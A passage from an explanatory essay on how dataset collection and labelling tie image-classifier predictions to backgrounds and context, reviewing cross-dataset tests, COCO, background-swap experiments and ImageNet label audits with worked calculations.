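| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

On average, the score fell by almost half. Torralba and Efros found this surprising because most of the datasets came from the internet. They also estimated that one LabelMe training picture of a car was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL one for a program tested on PASCAL. They described the value of existing datasets for real applications as "better than nothing, but not by much".

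The drops in the table also depend on the test sets, some of which are easier than others. For "person", the ImageNet classifier scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on average elsewhere, mainly because it did well on the easy pictures in Caltech-101 and MSRC. PASCAL's small drop for cars may have a similar cause. It is safer to compare different classifiers on the same test set. On Caltech-101, the car classifier trained on that dataset scored 96.9, and the other five averaged 39.4. On PASCAL, however, the car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 36.0, slightly more than the one trained on PASCAL.

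The drops must partly reflect differences in viewpoint and type of car, not setting alone. In a second task, the program classified one box at a time, with little of the surroundings included, and its average score for cars still fell from 72.4 to 44.8.

### Four kinds of bias

Torralba and Efros suggest several causes, including "selection bias", in which a dataset overrepresents certain kinds of pictures, such as street scenes, nature scenes or whatever a keyword search returns. A car dataset built from street scenes will contain few cars in fields.

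"Capture bias" arises because photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways. When Torralba and Efros searched Google for "mug", almost every mug had its handle on the right. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) also counts lighting preferences as capture bias, and these affect the setting. If people mostly photograph boats in sunshine, a blue sky becomes a cue for boats.

"Label bias" arises because different people may use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". The setting can influence that choice. If people say "lawn" when there is a house behind the grass, a program would need to use the house to predict the label, and it would be hard to call that a mistake.

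Torralba and Efros thought that researchers paid the least attention to "negative set bias", which concerns the pictures that do not show the object. They asked how anyone using a dataset like PASCAL could make sure that a boat classifier responds to the boat and not to the water below it or the shore behind it. They recommended including many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats.

The odds calculation for the dogsled shows why this should help. Suppose water appears in 95% of the boat pictures and 5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 19. If the collectors add empty lakes and rivers until water appears in 30% of the other pictures, the ratio drops to about 3.2, even though they have found no pictures of boats on land. But the boat pictures still give the program little practice with boats on trailers, and the absence of water still counts heavily against a boat. It multiplies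 the odds of a boat by 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, before the change and by 0.05 / 0.70, or about 0.07, afterwards.

Torralba and Efros tested whether each dataset's negative pictures, those without the target object, represented the rest of the world. They trained car detectors on one dataset at a time, then tested them on that dataset's cars mixed with negatives from all six datasets. Scores fell by 16% to 20% for PASCAL, LabelMe and SUN09, so the detectors were mistaking unfamiliar things for cars. ImageNet's score did not fall, which Torralba and Efros attributed to its varied negatives. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so each class has many pictures of other things to use as negatives, including some that share its setting. Torralba and Efros did not test the case of boats and water, which would have required a huge number of labelled pictures.

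None of these tests compares a dataset with the world. Torralba and Efros observe that this would require another dataset, which could have its own biases.

### Microsoft COCO

Torralba and Efros advised dataset builders to start with a large set of unlabelled pictures and have online workers label them, because a keyword search returns only certain kinds of pictures. *Microsoft COCO: Common Objects in Context* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) kept keyword search but changed the keywords. In the dataset's 328,000 pictures, workers outlined 2.5 million objects from categories that a four-year-old would recognise.

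Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid iconic images. They note that a web search for "bike" returns bikes in profile, unobstructed and near the centre of the image. They believed that programs already did fairly well on such pictures but struggled with objects in the background, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. They also wanted programs to use context more, especially for small or unclear objects. They therefore looked for objects in their natural surroundings and did not aim to separate the two.

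Like the PASCAL organisers, the COCO team searched Flickr, which has fewer iconic images than a web search. Searching Flickr for "dog" still tended to find large, centred dogs, but searching for "dog + car" found many more ordinary scenes. To the team's surprise, these scenes usually contained several other kinds of objects.

The team also searched for objects paired with scenes, using 40 scene words, half of them indoor and half outdoor, including "kitchen", "office", "harbor" and "beach". They chose scenes in which the objects they wanted often appeared. Searching for an object together with one of its usual places raises the share of pictures showing it there, so this step may have strengthened some links between object and setting. Lin and colleagues do not report how many pictures came from each query.

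Workers then looked through grids of 128 candidate pictures and removed the iconic ones, using examples from the team. For categories that rarely appeared with others, the team searched for the object alone and relied on this filtering.

COCO's labelling should capture objects in unusual places better than ImageNet's. Eight workers looked at each picture, and a category that even one worker reported went on to the next stage, where others could correct mistakes. In ImageNet, a picture that workers disagreed about needed more votes or was left out. A toaster in a garden is therefore more likely to be labelled in COCO, provided that the picture gets through the search and the filter.

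The resulting COCO pictures contain an average of 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories. ImageNet pictures average 3.0 objects and PASCAL pictures 2.3, both from fewer than two categories. Only 10% of COCO pictures show a single category, compared with over 60% in the other two datasets. Lin and colleagues calculated the ImageNet figures from the validation pictures for its detection task, because the training pictures had only one labelled object each.

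These counts partly depend on what the workers were asked to label. PASCAL has 20 categories and COCO has 91, so the same photograph of a kitchen would have a higher count under COCO's list. More importantly, they do not show whether the same objects keep appearing together. If every microwave had a fridge, an oven and a sink next to it, each picture of a microwave would have at least four categories, and a program could still find the microwave by looking for the oven.

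Lin and colleagues also repeated the cross-dataset test, training one version of a detector on PASCAL and another on COCO. The PASCAL-trained version scored 29.6 on PASCAL and 16.9 on COCO, while the COCO-trained version scored 26.8 on PASCAL and 19.1 on COCO. COCO is clearly harder, and training on it improved the detector's results on everyday scenes but lowered its overall score on PASCAL. They suggest that difficult pictures may act as noise for a model too simple to capture so much variety.

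### Skateboards without skaters

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, checked which objects appear together in a version of COCO with extra labels for backgrounds such as road and ceiling. In its training pictures, skis appear with a person 2,209 times and without one 29 times. Skateboards also usually appear with a person, and are mostly shown from similar viewpoints.

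To find the objects most affected, Singh and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and compared its average confidence in an object with and without a given companion:

bias of object b towards companion z = mean probability of b when z is present / mean probability of b when z is absent.

Both averages include only pictures that show b. For skateboards and people the ratio was 7.36, so the classifier's average confidence that a picture showed a skateboard was about seven times as high when a person was also there. Singh and colleagues took the 20 objects with the highest ratios, each with a companion that appeared in at least 20% of its pictures. They then measured average precision separately for pictures with and without the companion.

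| Object | Usual companion | Score with companion | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | person | 91.5 | 2.8 |
| Skateboard | person | 91.3 | 14.8 |
| Tennis racket | person | 97.6 | 53.5 |
| Car | road | 79.7 | 36.7 |
| Microwave | oven | 60.9 | 35.3 |
| Toaster | ceiling | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Mean of all 20 | | 66.2 | 24.5 |

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch and got 65.0 with the companion and 23.9 without. When they picked the 20 pairs again with their own classifier, 18 matched the original pairs.

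The result is solid, but the scores exaggerate the gap. Kim and colleagues report that the test set has 984 pictures of skis with a person, only 9 of skis without one, and 39,511 without skis. A hypothetical classifier might find 90% of the skis in both situations and wrongly report skis in 0.1% of the pictures that have none, or about 40. For skis with a person, about 886 of its 925 reports would be correct, or 96%. For skis without a person, only 8 of about 48 would be, or 17%. Average precision is calculated from such percentages, so it would be much lower for skis without a person even though the classifier recognises both equally well.

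The confidence ratio avoids this problem because it leaves out the pictures without skis. For skis it is 2.28, which is still a clear effect but much smaller than the gap between 91.5 and 2.8. Even this ratio may reflect more than the missing person, since Singh and colleagues noticed that lone skateboards appear from more varied angles. *Stranger Things* (2026) uses a more systematic test set, with scenes that show an object alone, then with one to four typical or atypical neighbours, such as a cow in a pasture or a cow with a toilet and a microwave.

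Singh and colleagues also tried to correct the classifier without collecting new pictures. The simplest method deleted every training picture that showed an object with its companion. This raised the score without companions from 24.5 to 28.4, but the score with them fell from 66.2 to 28.7 because it removed most of the useful pictures. Giving lone objects ten times the weight in training produced scores of 30.4 without companions and 60.8 with them.

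The paper's own best method splits the classifier's final features into two halves. When a training picture shows skis without a person, the method holds one half constant, so the other half has to learn what skis look like on their own. The classifier uses both halves for all other training pictures and in testing. The method scored 28.8 on objects without their companions and 66.0 on objects with them. For lone skis, the score rose from 2.8 to 27.0 on the same nine pictures, so the way the score is calculated does not fully explain the low starting score, although nine pictures are a small sample.

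COCO's richer scenes thus changed which things appear with an object, but strong correlations remained. Skis and skateboards appear with people partly because people use them. Skateboards also lean against walls, but COCO's collection process probably made such pictures rarer, because workers had to remove iconic images, such as one of a single skateboard, large and centred. Lin and colleagues also note that iconic pictures of scenes commonly lack people, so removing those would also favour pictures with people. Of the 886,000 objects that workers outlined in the 2014 training and validation pictures, nearly 270,000 are people.

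Nobody counted pictures of skateboards alone before and after the filter, so its effect on their number remains a guess. The effect of training on more such pictures is better established. Singh and colleagues kept the number of training pictures for each of the 20 objects fixed and varied the share without the object's companion. As that share rose, the ordinary classifier and both of their corrected versions got better at recognising the object on its own.

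## 2016 to 2026: tests with the object removed or the background replaced

Singh and colleagues had to compare different photographs of skateboards, some with skaters and some without. Researchers can also edit a single photograph. They can cover the object and test whether a classifier still predicts the right label, which measures the classifier's background-only accuracy, or they can keep the object and change the background.

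### Training without objects

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016), Zhu, Xie and Yuille blacked out the boxes that workers had drawn around objects in ImageNet pictures. They trained AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the 289,031 training pictures in which at least half of the area remained visible, and tested it on all 50,000 validation pictures with the boxes blacked out. It named the right class 14.41% of the time, and the right class was among its top five guesses 29.62% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.1% and 0.5%. When trained and tested on intact pictures, AlexNet named the right class 58.19% of the time.

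So ImageNet's backgrounds contain a lot of information about the labels. But the network trained on backgrounds had nothing else to learn from, so its result doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier relies on them. An AlexNet trained on intact pictures got only 3.83% on the blacked-out ones. It may have learned less about backgrounds because it could also learn from the objects, or the black rectangles may have lowered its accuracy. The reverse test suggests that unfamiliar pictures do lower accuracy, since the network trained on backgrounds got only 4.26% on intact pictures, which contain everything it had learned to use. The 3.83% therefore probably understates what the ordinary network had learned about backgrounds.

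Zhu and colleagues also trained a network on images cropped to the objects' bounding boxes, which reached 60.82% accuracy. Adding the background network's scores raised this only to 61.75%. Seeing the object apparently made most of the information in the background redundant, though the crops also contain some background around the object.

Zhu and colleagues then merged the 1,000 classes into 127 so that they could test people as well. Volunteers who knew the 127 classes spent about two minutes on each of 256 pictures. With the objects blacked out, the volunteers got 18.36% right and AlexNet got 41.65%. With only the objects visible, the volunteers got 81.25% and AlexNet got 75.32%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that networks put more emphasis on context than people do. However, the comparison on blacked-out pictures favours the network, because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of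 labelled pictures of that kind, and they mention no such training for the volunteers. It also tests how well people can use a background alone, which is little evidence of how much they use it when the object is visible.

None of these numbers measures how much of the background information comes from the world and how much comes from photographers and later selection steps.

### Animals at new camera sites

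Camera traps are fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Heat or motion triggers them, so they take pictures without a photographer. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used camera-trap images in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* to test whether a classifier can recognise familiar animals in an unfamiliar place.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" opens with three photographs of cows and the labels a commercial recognition service gave them. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For one photograph of cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another, they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are too few to prove much, so the paper adds a controlled test using 57,868 camera-trap pictures of 15 kinds of animals, such as coyotes and bobcats, at 20 sites in the American Southwest.

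One study further trained a network, pretrained on ImageNet, on pictures from ten sites. It then tested the network on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and at nine new sites in the same region.

| Input | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points |
| Animal cropped to its box | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points |

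Cropping away most of the background halved the difference, but the error rate still more than doubled at new sites. The crops keep a little background, and the sites also differ in lighting, distance to the animals, and cameras, some of which use infrared and others a white flash. The background therefore explains only part of the 22 points.

Adding more training pictures from the same ten sites improved accuracy at new sites only slightly. When Beery and colleagues trained a network on a quarter, half and all of the cropped pictures, its accuracy at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. They estimated that the network needed about 20 times as many examples of an animal to reach the same error at new sites as at familiar ones.

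Settings predict labels in these pictures too, even though no search engine was involved and nobody selected pictures that looked typical. Each site has its own mix of species, so a bush in front of a particular camera makes some animals more likely. Links between object and setting can therefore arise without web collection whenever a dataset covers only a few places, though web collection can strengthen them. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these pictures, together with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti, to test how well models perform when the region changes.

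### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues kept the object fixed and changed only the background, whereas a new camera site changes everything in the picture at once. They sorted 370 ImageNet classes into nine groups (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) to make ImageNet-9, which has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per group. Each picture has exactly one bounding box, and a program called GrabCut traced the object inside it. The team then removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand.

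They made seven variants of each picture. The last column gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, after training on all the intact ImageNet pictures in the nine groups. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | intact | intact | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | cut out | from another picture of the same group | 89.9% |
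| Only-FG | cut out | black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | cut out | from a random group | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | cut out | from the next group on the list | 71.2% |
| No-FG | black silhouette | intact | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-T | box filled with strips of the background | intact | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | black box | intact | 34.0% |

Between the original pictures and the random backgrounds, accuracy falls by 20.7 points. But 6.4 of those points disappear even when the new background comes from the right group, probably because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure the effect of the background as

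background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand,

which is 14.3 points here. The gap combines two effects, the loss of a helpful background and the presence of a misleading one. The black backgrounds give a rough way to separate them. Going from a matching background to black costs 5.8 points, and going from black to a random background costs another 8.5. This is only approximate, because a black background is itself unfamiliar to the network.

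The gap ranged from about 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine groups, and from 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues suspected that learning finer classes forces a network to rely on the object, but training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. More training pictures of the same groups made no noticeable difference, so they left open why training on all of ImageNet narrowed the gap.

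The most quoted result in "Noise or Signal" is that, for 87.5% of the cut-out objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's group instead of the object's. One insect background made the classifier answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

This is a worst case, and it depends on how many backgrounds one tries. If each background had an independent 1% chance of fooling the classifier about a given object, the chance that at least one of 207 would fool it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁷, or about 87.5%. In practice, a few backgrounds fool the classifier often and most do so rarely. The worst-case figure is relevant to someone worried about deliberate attacks, but it doesn't mean that a classifier will fail on 87.5% of objects in new places. On random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 in the table failed on 24.4%.

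Xiao and colleagues also compared predictions picture by picture, using a network trained only on the smaller ImageNet-9 set. In about 35% of the test pictures, the network was right about the intact picture but wrong about the same object on a random background. They describe these pictures as requiring their background, which is too strong, because the cutting and pasting must have caused some of the failures. The same network's accuracy fell 12 points, from 86.0% on intact pictures to 73.8%, even when the new backgrounds came from the right group and so were not misleading. The original background rarely did harm. For about 3% of the pictures, the network was wrong about both the intact picture and the background alone, but right about the object on a random background.

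Training on random backgrounds made networks depend much less on the background. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose from 53.6% to 71.5%, and accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to about 15%, close to chance. But accuracy on intact pictures dropped from 86.0% to 73.2%. In the earlier work by Zhang's group, training on shuffled backgrounds had barely lowered accuracy on ordinary PASCAL pictures, perhaps because a program that ignores the positions of patches benefits less from a coherent scene. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) propose automating this kind of background replacement.

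### Do more accurate networks use backgrounds more or less?

Xiao and colleagues concluded that more accurate models tend to depend less on backgrounds. A few weeks later, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) reported in *Time for a Background Check!* that more powerful networks exploit backgrounds more.

Sehwag and colleagues tested 32 existing networks, all trained on intact pictures. They dropped the ImageNet validation pictures in which the object covered less than 5% or more than 70% of the area, and painted the object white in the remaining 31,801.

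| Network | Accuracy on intact pictures | Accuracy with the object painted white |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 81.7% | 2.28% |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
| ResNeXt-101-32x48d | 87.4% | 5.88% |

The largest ResNeXt correctly labelled about 1,870 pictures without the object, compared with about 280 for ResNet-18. Guessing would get about 32 right.

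Sehwag and colleagues also kept the objects and replaced the backgrounds with plain white or a texture. All the networks lost accuracy, but the more powerful ones lost less. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that stronger networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone but lost less accuracy when the background changed. Among their five networks trained on all of ImageNet, the least accurate scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and had a background gap of 13.6 points, while the most accurate scored 20.6% and had a gap of 7.8 points.

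The two conclusions concern different quantities. Background-only accuracy measures how well a network can classify images from the background alone, while the background gap measures how often the background changes its answer when the object is present. A network can get better at recognizing both objects and backgrounds, and its answer then follows the object more often when the two conflict.

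The odds calculation from the dogsled example illustrates this, using invented numbers. Suppose a network must choose between "dog" and "fish", which are equally likely beforehand.

| | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for the right answer from the object | 10 | 1,000 |
| Likelihood ratio for the right answer from a typical background | 20 | 50 |
| Probability of the right answer from the background alone | 95% | 98% |
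| Odds of "dog" for a dog on a fish background | 10 / 20 = 0.5 | 1,000 / 50 = 20 |

The strong network draws more evidence from the background, yet it recognises the dog under water and the weak network does not. But if the dog is tiny or blurred, the strong network's ratio from the object may also drop to 10, making the odds of "dog" 10 / 50 = 0.2, compared with the weak network's 0.5. A more accurate network is therefore more reliable when a clearly visible object is in an odd place, but it may be less reliable when the object is hard to make out.

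### Newer networks and smaller objects

Both studies date from 2020, and networks have since become more accurate. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) repeated the replacement test with 13 networks. They cut out objects using ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with traced outlines, and pasted them onto photographs of scenes and textures ("real" backgrounds) or onto white, black and random noise ("abstract" backgrounds). The resulting dataset has 434,121 pictures. People rated how well the objects in each class had been cut out.

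| Network | Intact | Abstract backgrounds | Real backgrounds | Drop on real backgrounds | Same drop, best-rated classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1% | 37.9% | 32.7% | 25.4 | 22.4 |
| MobileNet V3 | 75.8% | 60.9% | 51.5% | 24.3 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 69.5% | 66.4% | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| ViT-L | 81.8% | 70.4% | 63.8% | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 79.5% | 75.3% | 9.5 | 4.9 |

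As in 2020, models that are more accurate on intact pictures tend to lose less, but there are exceptions. ViT-L, for example, is more accurate than ResNet-152 on intact pictures but loses more. The last column shows how much the results depend on the cut-outs. ConvNeXt-L's drop is 9.5 points across all classes and 4.9 for the best-rated classes. Piekarek and Szyc's summary gives it as 6.4 points, which matches the average for classes in the top two ratings.

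It is unclear which of these numbers is fairest. Leaving out badly cut classes removes some errors unrelated to context, but it may also remove the classes that depend on context most. On real backgrounds, average accuracy fell from 98.4% to 10.2% for "maypole" and from 73.7% to 0.4% for "neck brace". Both classes have a low rating. A person might also fail to recognise a neck brace without the neck, since only a curved piece of foam remains. Accuracy rose for some classes, including "hook", which went from 35.9% to 44.7% on real backgrounds and to 67.3% on abstract ones. The original photographs probably contained other things that could have been labelled instead.

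The size of the object matters at least as much as the choice of network. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, removed the objects from ImageNet pictures and let a program called LaMa paint over the hole. They then shrank each object's box to one of three sizes and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, either on its own repainted background or on one from another picture. These are the results for ConvNeXt-Base, which gets 85.9% on intact pictures:

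| Share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

For an object in the centre, a random background lowers accuracy by 12.4 points when the object fills a quarter of the picture and by 39.5 points when it fills a sixteenth. Moving the object to the corner has a smaller effect. The smallest objects are also blurrier, which lowers accuracy on every background, but blur alone cannot explain why the background matters three times as much. When the object provides less evidence, the background has more influence on the decision, as the odds calculation predicts.

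In a harder version of the test, Fatima and colleagues picked ten animal classes, mostly dog breeds, and placed the animals on backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-Base could recognise without the object, such as "snorkel", "maypole" and "volleyball". When the animals were at the smallest size and in the corner, the model's accuracy was 1.0%, compared with 38.6% for the same animals in the corner of their own backgrounds.

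They also found an exception to the pattern that more accurate networks are usually harder to mislead. They compared a plain ResNet-50 with one whose training pictures had been randomly altered, partly erased and blended together. The second network was more accurate on intact pictures (80.3% against 76.1%) but less accurate on quarter-sized objects in the corner of a random background (36.4% against 46.6%).

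### Leftover objects, telltale boxes and pasted edges

All these tests depend on the edit removing what it is meant to remove. Boxes sometimes cover only one of two dogs, or a few of the ants in a picture. Xiao and colleagues searched their test set for such leftovers by hand. Sehwag and colleagues knew about the ants but relied on comparing the networks with each other, assuming that a bad box affects all of them. But a powerful network may recognise a leftover ant that ResNet-18 misses, so part of the rise from 0.89% to 5.88% could reflect better object recognition. Xiao and colleagues found the same trend in their cleaned pictures, so leftovers are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

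A network can also recognise a covered object from the shape of the cover. In the ImageNet-9 table, ResNet-50 got 34.0% with a black box and 55.8% with a black silhouette, which shows the object's outline. Even a box shows the object's size and proportions. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a network trained on cut-out objects against black, so it could not have learned from backgrounds. It got about 23% on the background-only pictures, twice the rate for guessing. Zhu and colleagues trained their network on images with black rectangles, so it could have learned to use the rectangles' shapes, which probably account for some of its 14.41%.

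Differences in how the images were prepared make it risky to compare background-only accuracies across studies. AlexNet's 3.83% is higher than ResNet-18's 0.89%, although AlexNet is a much weaker network. Zhu and colleagues kept pictures with tiny objects, while Sehwag and colleagues dropped them because most networks still identified the class with the object removed, as with ping-pong balls. One study also used black patches and the other white ones.

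Filling the hole with a plausible background avoids the telltale patch, but the filling may put an object back. Xiao and colleagues decided against programs that learn how to fill holes, because such a program might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Fatima and colleagues used one of these programs, LaMa. They checked ImageNet's boxes against those of a separate object detector and judged leftover objects to be negligible, but this check doesn't cover what LaMa painted inside the boxes.

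Replacing the background can produce unrealistic pictures. The light may come from the wrong side, or the object may be the wrong size or in the wrong place, such as a fish in the sky. Mixed-Same controls for rough edges but not for unrealistic combinations of object and background, which are more common when backgrounds are chosen at random. The background gap may therefore partly measure a network's trouble with strange pictures in general. *ObjectCompose* (2024) uses text-to-image models to produce more natural backgrounds, and *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) looks for real photographs that contain a spurious cue but not the object. Other researchers have avoided editing by photographing real objects in unusual places.

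### Removing a cue inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ask at what point inside a network a cue can still be taken back. A network processes a picture in layers, and each layer turns the numbers for every region of the picture into new ones. Wang and Lu run the same network twice, once on the original picture and once on a copy without the cue. They then return to the first run, stop at one layer, and replace the numbers in the cue's region with those from the second run. The remaining layers work out the final score as usual. The result is

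W = (score with the cue − score after the replacement) / (score with the cue − score without the cue).

As an invented example, suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with a lake behind the bird and 5 without the lake. If a replacement in an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 5.3, W is 0.9 and the replacement has removed most of the lake's influence. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, W is 0.1.

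Their main tests use two artificial datasets whose makers deliberately tied the label to the setting. One, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto land or water. In 86% to 93% of cases, W fell to a low level and stayed there, typically from a layer 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then the water's influence had spread to other regions, including the bird's, and replacing the water region no longer helped.

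The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, can be misleading, because the influence persists only when the cues are removed late in the network. The finding doesn't affect tests that edit the picture itself, since a network that never receives the lake isn't influenced by it. The persistence is partly to be expected, because later layers are designed to combine information from different regions. Switching off the background regions in a late layer is therefore a poor way to make a classifier ignore the background.

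Wang and Lu used the result to build a correction that picks a suitable layer for each picture. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background from 75.8% to 93.8% and lowered average accuracy by half a point. Removing the cue from the picture instead gave 85.7% for the worst combination. The correction needs an outline of the cue for every picture, so somebody must already know which part of the setting is misleading the classifier.

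## 2019 to 2023: what audits of the labelling step found

Editing an image can show how much a classifier depends on the background, but not how that background became associated with the label. One possible cause is the manual check of ImageNet's images. From 2019, several groups studied this check by repeating parts of it with new workers.

### Rebuilding the test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use for testing, to find out whether years of tuning classifiers on the same pictures had inflated the scores. They searched Flickr for each synonym in a class's synset, starting with photographs from the year after ImageNet's collection ended. If a class had too few pictures, they widened the search in much the same way as ImageNet's builders had. The searches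 produced 208,145 candidate pictures.

The team sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's "relevance" order might have relied on programs trained on ImageNet. But date order also affects which scenes appear. The 2012 Olympics produced many similar pictures for the gymnastics class "horizontal bar", and the team had to remove the near-duplicates. PASCAL had similarly ended up with many pictures of Christmas trees.

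Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked the candidates in grids of 48, much as workers had for ImageNet. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who accepted it is called its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original validation pictures, so the same workers judged both old and new pictures.

Selection frequencies differ a lot between classes. African elephants scored between 0.8 and 1.0, while the fastener "nail" scored much lower because workers confused it with fingernails. Recht and colleagues therefore sorted each class's original pictures into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new pictures per class in the same proportions. They also checked all 10,000 pictures themselves and replaced the wrong ones.

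On the new set, ImageNetV2, classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best network from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random variation would account for about one point of the drop. If tuning on the old pictures had caused it, the newest networks should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were harder to classify.

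They also drew two other test sets from the same candidates, using stricter rules:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The three sets come from the same website and the same searches, and the team had removed the errors it found, but average accuracy still differs by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. Among correctly labelled pictures, those that nearly all workers accept are evidently also the easiest for classifiers. Recht and colleagues could not say what makes the others harder. They suggested small objects, photographic filters and unusual poses,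 but did not mention settings.

### Noise in the votes

The matched set should have been about as easy as the original pictures, because its average selection frequency with these workers was slightly higher (0.73, compared with 0.71). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the unexpected difference in difficulty to the small number of votes per picture.

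Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of workers would accept a clear picture and 60% would accept a doubtful one. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear, because they have already passed a vote, compared with 30% of the new candidates. A clear picture would get eight "yes" votes out of ten 19.4% of the time and a doubtful one 12.1% of the time, so this result is only 1.6 times as likely for a clear picture.

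| Source of the picture | Chance that it is clear before the vote | Chance after eight "yes" votes out of ten | Expected true selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80% | 87% | 86% |
| New candidates | 30% | 41% | 72% |

Pairing pictures with equal vote counts therefore fills the new set with pictures that workers would, on average, accept less often. Although the votes are unbiased, treating a noisy count as the true value causes an error when the two sources differed to begin with.

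Engstrom and colleagues checked this by collecting votes from 40 workers per picture. The most important change was that the original pictures now came out ahead, averaging 85.2% against 80.7% for the matched set. Both figures were also higher than in 2019, probably because the team paid more and admitted only workers with good records.

They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would have been if the two sets had the same true selection frequencies. Reweighting the pictures by the 40 votes reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because 40 votes still contain some noise, they applied a standard statistical correction, the jackknife, which reduced the gap to 4.6. Modelling the underlying frequencies gave their final estimate of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

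The 2019 votes support this explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the original votes per picture, the gap grew from 12 points to 14. Some of the remaining 3.6 points may also come from the voting. For example, workers had approved the old pictures twice, once when ImageNet was built and once in the later study, but had approved the new ones only in the later study.

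This correction explains most of the drop in accuracy on the matched set. The workers' votes remain just as important, because the correction depends on classifiers doing worse on pictures that fewer workers accept, as Recht and colleagues had found.

### Pictures with several objects

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) examined the question put to the workers. ImageNet's builders had asked them whether a picture contained an object of one particular class. That class came from the search query, so a picture found with "dogsled" could enter the dataset only as a dogsled. The workers did not know what the other classes were and were instructed to ignore other objects.

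Tsipras and colleagues took ten validation pictures from each of the 1,000 classes. For each picture, they collected the top five predictions of ten classifiers and added the ImageNet label, which gave about 14 labels per picture. Workers first judged each label separately, as in the original check. A new group then saw the most popular labels for a picture together, chose one for each distinct object and named the main object.

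Of the 10,000 pictures, 2,156 contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. Yet classifiers predicted the ImageNet label for such pictures much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random.

The class "pickelhaube", a spiked military helmet, shows how this might happen. Its pictures often contain a uniform, which workers tend to see as the main object and which has its own class, "military uniform". Tsipras and colleagues suspect classifiers learn that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but that the helmet seldom appears in pictures labelled "military uniform". A classifier that has learned this can predict which search a picture came from, which is a different task from recognising its main object.

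In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the validation set and found that recent classifiers had improved substantially less on these than on the original labels. Some of the apparent progress may therefore have come from fitting the quirks of the original labelling.

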